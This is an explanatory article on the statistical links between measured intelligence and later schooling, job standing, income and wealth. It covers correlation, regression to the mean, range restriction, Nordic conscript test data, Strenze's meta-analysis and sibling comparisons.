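# How much individual intelligence pays in income, leadership and influence

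## Test scores, correlations and what they can show

To study how intelligence relates to success in later life, psychologists, sociologists and economists usually give intelligence tests to a large number of people, preferably while they are young, and look years later at their schooling, jobs, incomes and sometimes the offices they hold. People who score higher tend to get more schooling, better jobs and more money. The correlation is strongest for schooling and weakest for income, and the people who lead firms and governments seldom have the very highest scores.

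Researchers disagree about how to interpret that last fact. It could mean that intelligence stops helping beyond some level. It could also result from a modest correlation, which produces unremarkable scores among people at the top even when more intelligence helps at every level. Telling these explanations apart requires some statistics and knowledge of what the tests contain.

### What the tests measure

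An intelligence test is a set of short problems with right and wrong answers. The test-taker picks the figure that completes a pattern, finds synonyms, does sums, and works out what shape a flat sheet of metal will take when folded. "Measured intelligence" means a person's score on such a test of reasoning, verbal and numerical ability. It leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by "clever", such as tact, wit and a sense of timing.

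People who do well on one kind of cognitive problem tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Those who know more synonyms, for example, also tend to be better at picturing how a flat piece of metal would fold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern early in the twentieth century and proposed that a single general factor explains it. General mental ability (GMA) is the modern name for what different cognitive tests have in common. It can't be observed directly, so statisticians estimate it from the correlations between subtests. A total over many varied subtests is a fair approximation, because skill at any one kind of puzzle has little effect on the sum. Why the subtests share so much is still disputed. They may all draw on one capacity, or on many separate skills that overlap or help each other develop during childhood. The total predicts income equally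 well either way.

Test makers now mostly use hierarchical models, with general ability at the top and a few broad skills beneath it. *Cognitive abilities*, a thesis on the Swedish military's test for conscripts, traces these models from Spearman to a Scandinavian version that equates general ability with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar material.

A raw mark doesn't show how a person compares with others, so psychologists convert it to the IQ scale, which has a population mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 15. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the mean, between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 scores above 130, and about one in 740 above 145. An IQ therefore shows a person's rank in a population. A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with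 70, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Average performance also changes over time, so test makers have to reset the mean periodically. *Secular trends in cognitive test performance*, a study of more than a million Swedish conscripts tested between 1970 and 1993, estimated gains of 1.2 to 1.5 IQ points a decade.

### Correlation and its square

A correlation (r) is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. The following example uses five invented people.

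| Person | IQ | Income (€) | Income on the best-fitting line (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30,000 | 34,000 |
| B | 90 | 50,000 | 37,000 |
| C | 100 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| D | 110 | 20,000 | 43,000 |
| E | 120 | 60,000 | 46,000 |

Multiplying each person's distance from the average IQ (100) by their distance from the average income (€40,000) and adding up the five products gives 300,000. The sum would have been 1,000,000 if the same five incomes had risen in exact step with IQ. The correlation is the ratio of these two sums, 0.3.

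The square of r is the share of the variance in income that goes with IQ. Here the best-fitting line rises by €300 for each IQ point, so the incomes it predicts run only from €34,000 to €46,000, while the real incomes run from €20,000 to €60,000. If we square each predicted income's distance from the average and add up the squares, the total is 9% of the same total for the real incomes. So r² is 9%, and the other 91% of the variance goes with everything else. Neither r nor r² shows what causes what. Wealthy parents might raise both a child's test score and the child's later salary, and r would then be positive even if the score had no effect on salary.

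### What to expect of a very high earner

Now suppose that all one knows about a person is a very high income. How intelligent is this person likely to be? Measure intelligence (x) and income (y) in SDs from their means, so that each has a mean of 0 and an average square of 1. On this footing r is the average of the product xy. The task is to find the line x = by that guesses intelligence from income with the smallest average squared error. The error is the average of (x − by)², which multiplies out to 1 − 2br + b², and this is smallest when b equals r. So the best guess for someone k SDs up in income is

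expected intelligence = r × k SDs,

with a variance of 1 − r² left over around the guess. Humphreys (1978) used the same equations to estimate a child's IQ from a parent's, or the reverse, and pointed out that the first needs only a roughly straight relation. The normal curve becomes necessary for going further, for instance to work out the chance of passing some high mark. If the two traits are jointly normal, the averages lie exactly on the line however far out one goes.

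A reasonable range for r, the correlation between intelligence and income, is 0.2 to 0.3. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, found a correlation of about 0.2 by pooling longitudinal studies. For someone 4 SDs above the mean in income, the expected IQ is 112 if r is 0.2 (0.8 SD above the mean) and 118 if r is 0.3 (1.2 SDs above). Real incomes are far too skewed to fit a normal curve, so "4 SDs" is best read as a rank, about one person in 30,000. IQs at this rank would vary around the expected value with an SD of 14 to 15 points, nearly as much as in the whole population. If r is 0.2, about one in five of these earners would have an IQ below 100.

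A straight-line relation therefore predicts an unremarkable IQ for a top earner, even though another IQ point adds as much to expected (standardised) income at 150 as at 90.

People who are extreme on one of two imperfectly correlated traits are on average less extreme on the other, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. *The Regression Effect*, a Duke University course page, explains it with a test and a retest. A very high first score may come from someone of even higher ability who had bad luck, or from someone of lower ability who had good luck. The second case is more common because there are more people of lower ability, and since their good luck may not repeat, the second score tends to be lower. Inventing a special cause for the drop is called the regression fallacy.

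The same thing happens with wealth. *Why the tails come apart*, an online essay from 2014, imagines a world in which wealth depends on intelligence and conscientiousness, equally and independently. Suppose ten people are at +4 SD in intelligence. None of the ten is likely to reach +2 SD in conscientiousness, which only about one person in 44 does. But for every ten people at +4 SD there are around 500 at +3 SD, and some eleven of those will reach +2 SD in conscientiousness, for a total of 5 against the typical 4 of the cleverer group. The richest people come out of the larger crowd just below the top, although in this world more intelligence always helps. (The essay puts r² where the rule needs r. The slip is not harmless: if r² is 0.5, r is 0.71, and someone 4 SDs up on one trait is expected to be 2.8 SDs up on the other, against the essay's 2.)

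None of this rules out a threshold above which more intelligence no longer goes with more success. According to the essay, being too tall or too clever might have hidden drawbacks in some fields. But a low average IQ among the rich is not evidence of such a threshold. If the relationship is a straight line, the average IQ of earners rises gradually with income all the way to the top. A flat stretch, like the one Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) report for Swedish men in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, would depart from that line and need its own explanation.

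### The same link read from the other side

A person with an IQ of 145 is 3 SDs above the mean. If the correlation between IQ and income (r) is 0.2, their expected income is 0.6 SD above the mean, near the 73rd percentile. If r is 0.3, it is 0.9 SD above, near the 82nd. Either income is comfortable but not exceptional. The top 1% of incomes begins 2.33 SDs above the mean. With r at 0.2, this person's expected income is 1.73 SDs below that threshold, and incomes among people with the same IQ have a spread of 0.98 SD. Assuming a normal distribution, their chance of reaching the top 1% is about 3.9%, or about 6.7% with r at 0.3, compared with 1% for someone picked at random.

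A correlation that accounts for only 4% of the variance in income roughly quadruples the odds that someone with an IQ of 145 will reach the best-paid 1%. More than nine in ten people with that IQ still never get there. People with such high IQs are also so rare that they make up only a small share of top earners. In a country of ten million adults, about 13,500 would have an IQ above 145, and perhaps 600 to 1,100 of them would be among the 100,000 best paid.

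Finnish records allow a rough check of the figures above. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary paper, linked the military test scores of Finnish men to their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. Men in the top percentile of cognitive scores had wages in the country's top 1% in 11% of the years observed. That is higher than the figures above, but two features of the study make the link look stronger. The top 1% was measured among all wage earners, including women and the young, and more than 1% of mid-career men surely earn that much, whatever their scores. Terviö also weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible.

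### Samples that leave people out

Both calculations assume a sample of the whole population, but many studies look only at students, employees or managers. When a sample covers only part of the population's range, the correlation is distorted, usually by being weakened. This is called range restriction. If r is 0.5 in the whole population and a researcher keeps only people of above-average intelligence, r drops to about 0.33. The slope of the line stays the same, so an extra IQ point still goes with the same average difference in the outcome. The correlation falls because IQ varies less within the sample and so accounts for a smaller share of the differences in outcome.

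The effect appears in schools, where correlations between intelligence and academic performance are only 0.24 and 0.23 at the higher levels of education, much lower than in elementary school (Strenze, 2015). Strenze suggests this is probably because weaker students drop out at each transition, so those who remain differ less. The same problem can make other traits look like better predictors than they are. According to *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, another online essay, researchers often report that a favourite trait, such as emotional intelligence, predicts better than IQ in samples already selected for high IQ. That selection narrows the spread of IQ but not of the other trait.

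Studying only people who already hold a post is even riskier, because selection can change the correlation between two traits that both helped them get it. This effect is called Berkson's paradox. A reader's comment under *Why the tails come apart* gives an example. American applicants with high marks in the mathematical part of the SAT, a college entrance test, tend to have high verbal marks too. Within a single college the two can correlate negatively, because the college admits people with about the same total, so a student who got in with weak mathematics marks must have had strong verbal marks.

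If intelligence and social skill correlate at 0.3 in the population, and leadership posts go to the tenth of people with the highest sum of the two scores, the correlation among leaders is about -0.5. An observer who met only leaders would conclude that clever people are bad with others. If luck makes up half the variance in who gets chosen, the correlation among leaders is about 0.04, and the observer would see no link. The correlation in the population is 0.3 in both cases. Whether a study hides the link or reverses it depends on how strictly leaders are selected for the two traits, which researchers rarely know.

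### The Swedish and Finnish conscript tests

The best protection is a test given to nearly everyone, before anybody has succeeded or failed. The Nordic armies have given men such a test. The Swedish Defence University's *Follow-up of the Swedish Enlistment Battery (SEB)* dates the first versions of the Swedish test to the 1940s, and the university introduced the newest, with six subtests, in 2025. The studies of adult careers used older versions. One used a four-part test of verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, according to *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

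*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Enlistment took two days, usually at 18, before any university course could affect the results. Around 90% of men born between 1951 and 1980 went through it, and they had reason to try because better results led to more rewarding placements. Each man received an enlistment cognitive score from 1 to 9. The middle 20% of men receive a 5, the next 17% a 6, the next 12% a 7, the next 7% an 8, and the top 4% a 9. The percentages for scores from 4 down to 1 match those for 6 up to 9.

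Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, measured noncognitive ability with a psychologist's rating from the enlistment interview. Dal Bó and colleagues used a version of this rating, a leadership score also from 1 to 9, that sums up social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. Only men with a cognitive score of 5 or more, about 60% of the total, sat the leadership interview, and the psychologist saw their cognitive scores beforehand. The leadership and cognitive scores correlate at 0.34. Excluding the other 40% probably lowers that correlation, and the psychologist's knowledge of the cognitive scores may well raise it.

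In the same study, the correlation between the cognitive score and a measure of earnings is just 0.17. The measure compares each man's earnings with those of others of similar age, schooling and line of work in the same municipality. It therefore leaves out any income that intelligence brings through a degree or a better-paid industry, so 0.17 does not reflect the whole return.

The Finnish test has three parts, covering visual patterns, words and arithmetic, each with 40 multiple-choice questions. Instead of an interview, conscripts answer 218 yes-or-no questions, which yield eight scores for traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. Finnish men take both tests in their first weeks of service, so those who never serve are missing. Terviö has results for about 80% of native-born men in the cohorts he studied, but for only 69% of those who later fell in the bottom tenth of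 earners. Finland also uses a nine-point scale, but for years the military kept the same cutoffs as results gradually rose. By the mid-1990s the average conscript scored 5.87, and the top step held more men than intended.

Both countries' scales have a more serious limit for studying exceptional minds, because everyone above a cutoff gets the same score. The top Swedish score, 9, starts at about 1.75 SDs above the mean, an IQ of roughly 126, so men with IQs of 127 and 160 both get a 9. If scores follow the normal curve, the average man with a 9 has an IQ near 132, and only about one in thirty has an IQ above 145. Because the scale has a mean of 5 and an SD of 2, a company staffed entirely by people 3 SDs above the mean would appear to be only 2 SDs above it. Terviö found that 29% of Finland's top 1% of earners were in the highest category, but the nine-point score can't rank those men against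 each other.

The Swedish records can show whether men who score one standard deviation above average do better than average men, but not whether men with an IQ of 160 do better than men with an IQ of 130. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses the records to compare chief executives with other professions.

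## Pooled studies of education, occupation and income

The Nordic military tests cover the men of two countries. Strenze combined a wider set of longitudinal studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, and found the correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence and income. The pooled correlations with intelligence are much higher for education (about 0.55) and occupation (about 0.45). He also pooled the correlations of all three outcomes with school grades and with parental socioeconomic status (SES, meaning the parents' education, occupation and income).

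### How Strenze chose and combined the studies

Strenze wanted people to be tested before their careers, so that success could not have raised their scores. He required at least three years between the test and the measurement of success. Most people in a sample had to be under 25 when they took the test and at least 20 when researchers recorded their success. He accepted tests of general ability or aptitude and rejected tests of school achievement. He measured occupation mostly with scales that rank jobs by prestige, and he measured income by the person's own earnings rather than the household's.

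To avoid range restriction, he excluded studies of college students, a single employer's staff or a single occupation. He also dropped samples that researchers had deliberately narrowed, such as a well-known American study of children with IQs over 135. When a published study omitted the correlation he needed, he calculated it himself if the raw data were public.

He ended up with 85 data sets, 49 of which contained intelligence scores. Thirty-six of the 49 came from the United States, six from the United Kingdom, two from New Zealand, and one each from Australia, Estonia, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The pooled figures therefore describe rich Western countries, and mainly the United States.

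The samples ranged from 60 people to 339,951. Strenze gave larger samples more weight, but counted any sample above 7,000 as if it had 7,000, so that a few giants would not settle the result. He then corrected for measurement error. People misremember their incomes, and they score a little differently each time they sit a test, and both kinds of error pull a correlation towards zero. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. For education the average observed correlation was 0.48. With typical reliabilities of 0.89 for reported schooling and 0.83 for the tests, it becomes

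0.48 / √(0.89 × 0.83) = 0.56.

The correction raises the figure for income from 0.16 to 0.20. These adjustments are small enough that readers who distrust them can use the raw figures and reach much the same conclusions.

The table gives Strenze's corrected correlations. The "best" samples are those with an average age below 19 at testing and above 29 when the researchers measured success.

| Predictor | Education | Occupation | Income |
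|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, all samples | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Intelligence, best samples | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Index of parental SES | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Father's education | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Mother's education | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Father's occupation | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Parental income | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Squaring the correlations from the best samples gives the share of variance associated with intelligence, which is about 31% for education, 20% for occupational standing and 5% for income.

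The underlying correlations also differ between populations, which the averages don't show. For income, Strenze estimated that 95% of them lie between -0.01 and 0.40 across all samples, and between 0.10 and 0.35 in the best samples. A new study may therefore find a correlation above or below 0.2.

Two earlier meta-analyses arrived at different figures for income, largely because they used different methods and samples. Bowles, Gintis and Osborne (2001) got 0.15, but they averaged regression coefficients from studies that controlled for other predictors. Ng and colleagues (2005) got 0.27 from eight studies, which tended to sample people from a single organisation or occupation. Strenze's figure falls between the two and measures the simple correlation between test scores and later income in the general population.

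### Intelligence against family background and grades

In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Herrnstein and Murray argued that intelligence predicts success far better than family background does. Their critics replied that they had measured family background badly, and that a proper measure would predict success at least as well as the test score.

In Strenze's results, intelligence predicts education, occupation and income slightly better than the parental SES index does, but the margins for education and income are tiny. He describes intelligence as "not an overwhelmingly better predictor" than parental SES or grades. Because the rows of his table draw on different samples, he also compared intelligence and parental SES within the samples that had both. For education, the difference was statistically significant in 11 of 15 such samples, and intelligence was the better predictor in eight of those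 11. For occupation, intelligence was the better predictor in all seven of the significant comparisons. For income, only five of 12 comparisons were significant, and parental SES was the better predictor in three of them.

Test scores correlate with success about as strongly as parental SES does, which is evidence against the common objection that clever children succeed only because they have well-off parents. If parental SES were the only reason test scores go with success, the correlation between score and success would equal the correlation between SES and success multiplied by the correlation between SES and score. Because the correlation between SES and score is well below 1, the product would be clearly smaller than the correlation between SES and success. For education, the SES correlation is 0.55, so the product would be well under that, but the actual figure is 0.56. Strenze concluded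 that intelligence has some influence of its own. His argument rules out parental SES, as he measured it, as the only explanation. But families differ in many other ways (he mentions neighbourhood, number of siblings and divorce), so comparisons between brothers and sisters are a better test of whether the link is causal.

Grades predict later education about as well as intelligence does, which is unsurprising because schools and colleges admit people on their grades. But they barely predict income. This weakness seems limited to secondary school grades, since a separate meta-analysis that Strenze cites found a correlation of 0.28 between college grades and income. An average mark also means different things in a demanding school and an easy one. Strenze could not adjust for this, so his figures for grades are probably somewhat too low.

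### Why the link weakens between school and pay

Schools set tasks that resemble the problems in an intelligence test. Many colleges also select students with entrance tests, and Strenze points out that the main American ones, the SAT and the ACT, correlate strongly with conventional IQ tests. Admitting students on such a test creates a correlation between IQ and college education, whatever the test measures. Fewer employers test applicants this way. Tittle and Rotolo (2000) found a closer link between IQ and income in American states where employers used standardised tests more. Strenze considers the data too weak to say how much of the overall link comes from testing.

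Education is only weakly correlated with pay. In the meta-analysis by Ng and colleagues, education level was the best predictor of salary, but the correlation was just 0.29. If intelligence raised income only through schooling, its expected correlation with income would be about 0.16, which is its correlation with education (0.56) multiplied by 0.29. The pooled figures of 0.20 to 0.23 are a little higher, so intelligence may also raise income in other ways. But even if intelligence and schooling were perfectly correlated, schooling alone could produce a correlation between intelligence and income of no more than 0.29.

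A job's standing also does not always match its pay. Lang and Kell explain in *General Mental Ability and Specific Abilities* that some prestigious jobs, such as judge, have a fixed state salary, and that people take them for the standing and security. They give oil and gas diving as an example of a job that pays very well but has little prestige because hardly anyone has heard of it. A clever person who becomes a judge instead of taking a better-paid job raises the correlation of intelligence with occupational standing and lowers its correlation with income.

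Some of the weakness may come from how researchers measure income. Strenze corrected for errors in self-reported income using studies that asked people the same question again a few months later. This correction doesn't account for real changes in income from year to year, which make a single year's income a poor measure of what someone earns over a career. Schooling doesn't have this problem, because a degree is permanent.

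The strength of the link also depends on the country. Strenze plotted estimates by Hanushek and colleagues (2013) of how much higher numeracy raises income in 22 countries, based on an international survey of adult skills. The effect was largest in the United States and among the smallest in Sweden and Norway. He warns that the survey's tests are not strictly intelligence tests and that 22 countries are few. Even so, the pattern matters because much of the best research on top earners and leaders relies on Swedish military records, and a modest return in Sweden may partly reflect the country's narrow spread of wages.

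### Age at testing and age at success

A correlation between intelligence and income also depends heavily on when researchers ask about income. Strenze sorted his samples by age at the time when the researchers measured success, with these results:

| Age when success was measured | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 25–29 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 30–34 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
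| 35–39 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 40–44 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 45–49 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 50–78 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

In their early twenties, people with high scores earn no more than anyone else. Many of them are presumably still studying or have just started at the bottom of a profession, while others their age have already worked full-time for several years. By the late thirties, the correlation between scores and income is 0.31. It looks lower after 40, but each of the last three income figures is based on only four to seven samples, and different rows draw on different studies, so the apparent peak may be an accident. The table does show that a study of people in their twenties will understate the link with income. Ten of Strenze's income samples contributed figures for ages 20 to 24, which helps explain why his best samples give a higher average than the full set.

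Strenze reads the rise as support for the gravitational hypothesis, the idea that people drift over the years towards jobs that suit their abilities. The rival idea is that the advantage of ability fades as slower learners catch up through practice. That may well happen with a routine task, but Strenze argues that keeping and improving a position in the labour market never becomes routine.

The correlations also vary with age at testing, most clearly for education. Scores from children aged 3 to 10 correlate at 0.42 with later education, scores from ages 11 to 15 at 0.57, and scores from ages 19 to 23 at 0.61. The correlation with occupation also rises, though less regularly, from 0.35 to 0.47. The correlation with income doesn't rise steadily with age, but it is again highest in the oldest group, at 0.33.

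A test at sixteen predicts a person's future schooling considerably better than a test at four. Sociologists tend to explain this by saying that older people's scores reflect more experience, including the schooling and advantages that help a career. Behaviour geneticists answer that genes account for more of the differences in test scores as people grow up, so an adult's score is a better measure of lasting ability. Strenze's data fit both explanations, and he does not choose between them. By his reading of the evidence, young children's scores are almost as reliable over a few months as adults', so random error explains little of the pattern.

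Strenze's measurements of success run from 1929 to 2003, and he found no consistent change in their correlation with intelligence over that period. *The Bell Curve* had claimed that intelligence mattered more as the twentieth century went on. In a regression that adjusted for the ages of the samples, the correlation with education rose slightly and the correlation with occupation fell considerably. Strenze saw no sensible reason why the two should move in opposite directions, and concluded that the link had been roughly stable.

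### Reviews and data since 2007

Researchers have continued to pool studies in this area, though often to answer a different question from Strenze's. Korous and colleagues (2022) reviewed fourteen meta-analyses on cognitive ability and socioeconomic status (SES). Rakesh (2024), in *Associations of socioeconomic status with cognitive function, language*, cites the review as evidence that young people from higher-SES families tend to have better thinking skills and school results. In that research the family's position is the starting point and the child's ability is the outcome, so the fourteen meta-analyses are not fourteen repetitions of Strenze's work. Rakesh adds that reviewers, including Korous and colleagues, complain that little is known about the mechanisms linking the two.

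Newer research examines whether a single score leaves out useful information. In *More than General Intelligence*, Edwards and DeYoung (2026) used two long-running American surveys, the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth that began in 1979 and 1997. Before they had careers, 11,914 people in the older survey and 7,008 in the newer one took ten military aptitude tests. Edwards and DeYoung extracted a general factor and three specific abilities, each statistically independent of it: "tech" (knowledge of cars, tools, machines and electronics), "speed" (quick clerical work and sums) and "math-verbal" (mathematics and language skills). The specific abilities predicted respondents' later education, income and occupational status, even among siblings.

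Edwards and DeYoung conclude that specific abilities have 30–57% of the importance of general intelligence. This percentage compares correlations, so the specific abilities explain only 9–32% as much variance as general intelligence does. Because they are independent of the general factor, the variance they explain adds to the variance it explains. If general intelligence alone correlates at 0.23 with income, adding the specific abilities would raise the combined correlation to between 0.24 and 0.26. Edwards and DeYoung's result is therefore compatible with the old finding they set out to challenge, that specific abilities add little to a prediction.

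Specific abilities make a larger difference to the kind of work people do. Mechanics, metal workers and engineers had high tech scores, while lawyers and religious workers had low ones. Among men, tech ability was related to occupation about 80% as strongly as general intelligence was. But knowing a lot about car engines can raise a teenager's tech score, and that knowledge may come from a talent for machines or just from liking cars. Either would help explain a later job in a garage.

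Lang and Kell show how much such conclusions depend on the method. They had ability scores from a large national sample of American school pupils, their pay and job prestige 11 years later, and their income 51 years later. When they entered GMA into the analysis first, it nearly always explained most of what the tests could explain. When they analysed the same data by dividing up the overlap between the tests without giving GMA priority, specific abilities explained most of it. The first method makes sense if a general ability causes the specific ones, but nobody has settled whether it does.

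### Income without wealth: Zagorsky's Americans

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, looked at wealth and money troubles as well as income. He used the 1979 American survey that Edwards and DeYoung later analysed. His 7,403 participants had taken the military's aptitude test when they were young, and were mostly in their forties when they answered the questions he used in 2004.

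Their test scores correlated at 0.30 with income, according to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure that reproduces Zagorsky's scatterplot. This is higher than Strenze's average but well inside the range he found. The two results are not fully independent, because Strenze also used this survey. Holding other factors constant, Zagorsky estimated that each additional IQ point goes with $234 to $616 more income a year. (Ohio State University's 2007 press release on the study, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds*, gives $202 as the lower figure.) At that rate, a gap of 30 points, the distance from an average person to someone in the top 2%, would go with roughly $7,000 to $18,500 more a year.

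Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Scientific American reported that, in his data, people with an IQ of about 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of about 110. Financial distress varied irregularly with IQ. The share of people who had maxed out a credit card was 7.7% among those with an IQ of 75 or less, peaked at 12.1% around 90, fell to 5.4% around 115 and then rose again. Among people with an IQ above 125, about 6% had maxed out a card and 11% sometimes missed payments.

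Zagorsky told the university's press office that IQ "has really no relationship to your wealth", which goes further than his analysis. He compared people in similar circumstances, but intelligence may increase wealth partly by changing those circumstances. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports from the same study that each extra year of schooling, beyond a certain point, was associated with more than $2,200 in additional net worth, and divorce with a loss of more than $28,000. These figures suggest that he held schooling constant when he estimated the effect of IQ. If so, his estimate leaves out any wealth that clever people gain by staying longer in education, and would show only that a higher score brings no clear gain in wealth among people with the same schooling and family history. That is still surprising, because higher scorers earn more. Zagorsky suspected that they save less, but he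 had no data on saving to confirm this.

### How well test scores predict job performance

Pay is an indirect sign of how well someone works. Industrial psychologists have compared test scores with job performance itself, usually as rated by a supervisor. The classic estimate of the correlation is about 0.5. Strenze quotes 0.53 from a meta-analysis by Hunter and Hunter (1984), which covered 425 samples and 32,124 workers, and 0.51 from Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Other measures of performance give lower correlations, such as 0.38 when workers carry out a sample of their job under test conditions.

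For decades, textbooks presented the correlation of 0.51 between cognitive ability and job performance as one of the firmest results in applied psychology. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. They reanalyzed existing data because they objected to how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction.

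An employer can only rate the people it has hired, so researchers scale the observed correlation up to estimate what it would be among everyone who applied. If U is the applicants' SD divided by the employees' SD, the corrected correlation is

Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

For example, an observed correlation might be 0.25. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and if their ratings have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for that raises the correlation to 0.32. If the employees' scores also have only two thirds of the applicants' spread, so that U is 1.5, correcting for that raises it to 0.46. Most of the increase comes from the second correction, whose size depends on U.

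Earlier researchers had taken U from a minority of studies, in which firms tested applicants and later rated the ones they hired, and applied it to all the studies. In most of them, however, researchers had tested existing employees, whom the firm had usually chosen on other grounds. Such selection narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that those grounds correlate with the test. Suppose a firm hires the half of its applicants who do best in interviews, and interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores. The employees' scores then keep about 92% of the applicants' spread. To reduce the spread to two thirds, the interview would have to correlate at about 0.93 with the test, and no interview does. Sackett and colleagues therefore advised against correcting studies of existing staff without good evidence of how much selection had narrowed the spread.

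A year later, Sackett and another group of colleagues published *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023). They pooled only studies from this century, 113 in all, with about 40,000 workers. The corrected correlation was 0.22.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected to the advice against correction. They argued that range restriction among existing staff need not be small, and that leaving it uncorrected makes the test look weaker than it is. Their objection has some merit, because the interview example assumes a single round of selection, whereas real employees have usually passed through several. They chose which jobs to apply for, passed an initial screening, and then stayed while others left or lost their jobs. Sackett and colleagues replied the same year and kept to their recommendation. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined both overcorrection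 and a decline over time in a meta-analysis that tracked range-restriction estimates and the correlations themselves across the years.

Settling the argument requires records of how widely scores varied among the original applicants, which few firms keep, so more algebra won't help. The figure of 0.51 is the hardest to defend because it comes from applying a correction to all studies that suits only some of them. The figures of 0.31 and 0.22 may be too low, but nobody has yet measured the shortfall well.

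These studies are also narrower in scope than Strenze's, because they compare people who do the same job, and he excluded samples of that kind. Test scores may be a poor guide to which surgeons are best even if they strongly predict who becomes one. Lang and Kell also note that the few studies of job performance and career progress have found only a weak association between them. An employer who hires someone one SD above the average applicant in test score can expect performance about half an SD above average if the old estimate is right, and about a fifth of an SD if the newest one is. The lower figure is about the same size as the pooled correlation between intelligence and income.

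## Brothers, sisters, twins and genetic scores

A man who scored well at 18 and earns well at 40 may owe both to the home he grew up in. Strenze could rule out parents' socioeconomic status as the whole explanation, but researchers can adjust only for the features of a home that have been measured. Comparing children of the same parents avoids this problem, because nothing they have in common can explain why one earns more than the other.

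### A term for each family

Write the income of child i in family j as

income(i, j) = a(j) + b × IQ(i, j) + e(i, j).

The number b is the return to intelligence. The family term a(j) has one value for all the children of family j, and stands for everything that raises or lowers their incomes equally. The last term, e, collects whatever is peculiar to one child, including luck. Subtracting one sibling's equation from the other's gives

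income gap = b × IQ gap + gap in e.

The family term drops out, so researchers don't need to measure it. In larger families, they remove it by subtracting the family average from each child's figures.

This removes the effects of parents' schooling, wealth and religion, and of the genes that siblings share. But full siblings share only about half of their parents' varying genes. If a genetic variant makes people both quicker at puzzles and less prone to illness, the cleverer sibling will tend to be healthier too, and b will include income that comes from good health. *Income Inequality and IQ* (Murray, 1998) lists other things that siblings don't share, such as events in the womb, accidents, friends and the way their parents treat them.

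Birth order can also bias sibling comparisons. According to *Study: Older Siblings Have Higher IQs*, a Live Science article, first-borns among more than 100,000 Norwegian brothers scored 2.3 IQ points higher on average than their younger brothers. If first-borns also earn more for reasons unrelated to intelligence, a sibling comparison will overstate the effect of intelligence on income. The bias should be small, since 2.3 points is a small part of the usual gap between siblings.

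The family term also assumes that a family stays the same while its children grow up. *It Runs in the Family*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of 505,440 Norwegian men in which brothers born a year apart had more similar IQs than brothers born seven years apart. The researchers took this as a sign that the family environment affects intelligence. A business may fail or a marriage may end in those seven years, and the subtraction doesn't remove the effects of events that only one brother lived through. Parents may also respond to the differences between their children. If they pay for extra lessons for the weaker child, the income gap narrows and b comes out too low, but it comes out too high if they give the cleverer child more help.

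### American siblings before and after the family term

The best-known sibling comparisons grew out of the argument over *The Bell Curve*. Critics had complained about the book's index of parental SES. *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve* (Korenman and Winship, 1995) tested that complaint using the book's own data, which came from the American youth survey that began in 1979. The survey had recruited whole households, so 5,863 of its 12,686 participants had a brother or sister who also took part.

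Among 1,579 siblings who worked all year, the coefficient for the effect of the test score on annual earnings was $5,548 when Korenman and Winship controlled for the SES index. When they replaced the index with a term for each family, it was $5,317, or 4% lower. The second figure has a standard error of $852, so the true one could plausibly lie anywhere from about $3,600 to $7,000. In this sample, family background seems to have hardly inflated the estimate for earnings in *The Bell Curve*. For years of schooling, the coefficient fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.59 to 0.45, with standard errors of only 0.02. Murray, who co-wrote the book, described all the differences between the two methods as only fractional, which is fair for earnings but understates the drop for schooling.

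Murray also made his own, stricter comparison, using only full siblings who had lived with both biological parents at least until the younger one was seven. This left 3,802 people, who formed 2,859 pairs. An extra IQ point went with $446 more in 1993 earnings when he treated them as unrelated and controlled for parental socioeconomic status, and $453 more when he compared siblings with each other.

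To illustrate this with actual families, he picked pairs in which one sibling had an IQ from 90 to 109 and the other had an IQ outside that range. The siblings in the middle range had median earnings of $22,000. The table shows how much more or less the others earned than their own brother or sister.

| IQ of the other sibling | Pairs with earnings data | Average IQ gap | Gap in years of education | Median earnings gap | Mean earnings gap |
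|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 99 | +21.8 | +1.9 | +$11,500 | +$17,786 |
| 110–119 | 257 | +11.8 | +1.3 | +$4,000 | +$4,407 |
| 80–89 | 295 | −11.2 | −0.8 | −$5,000 | −$5,792 |
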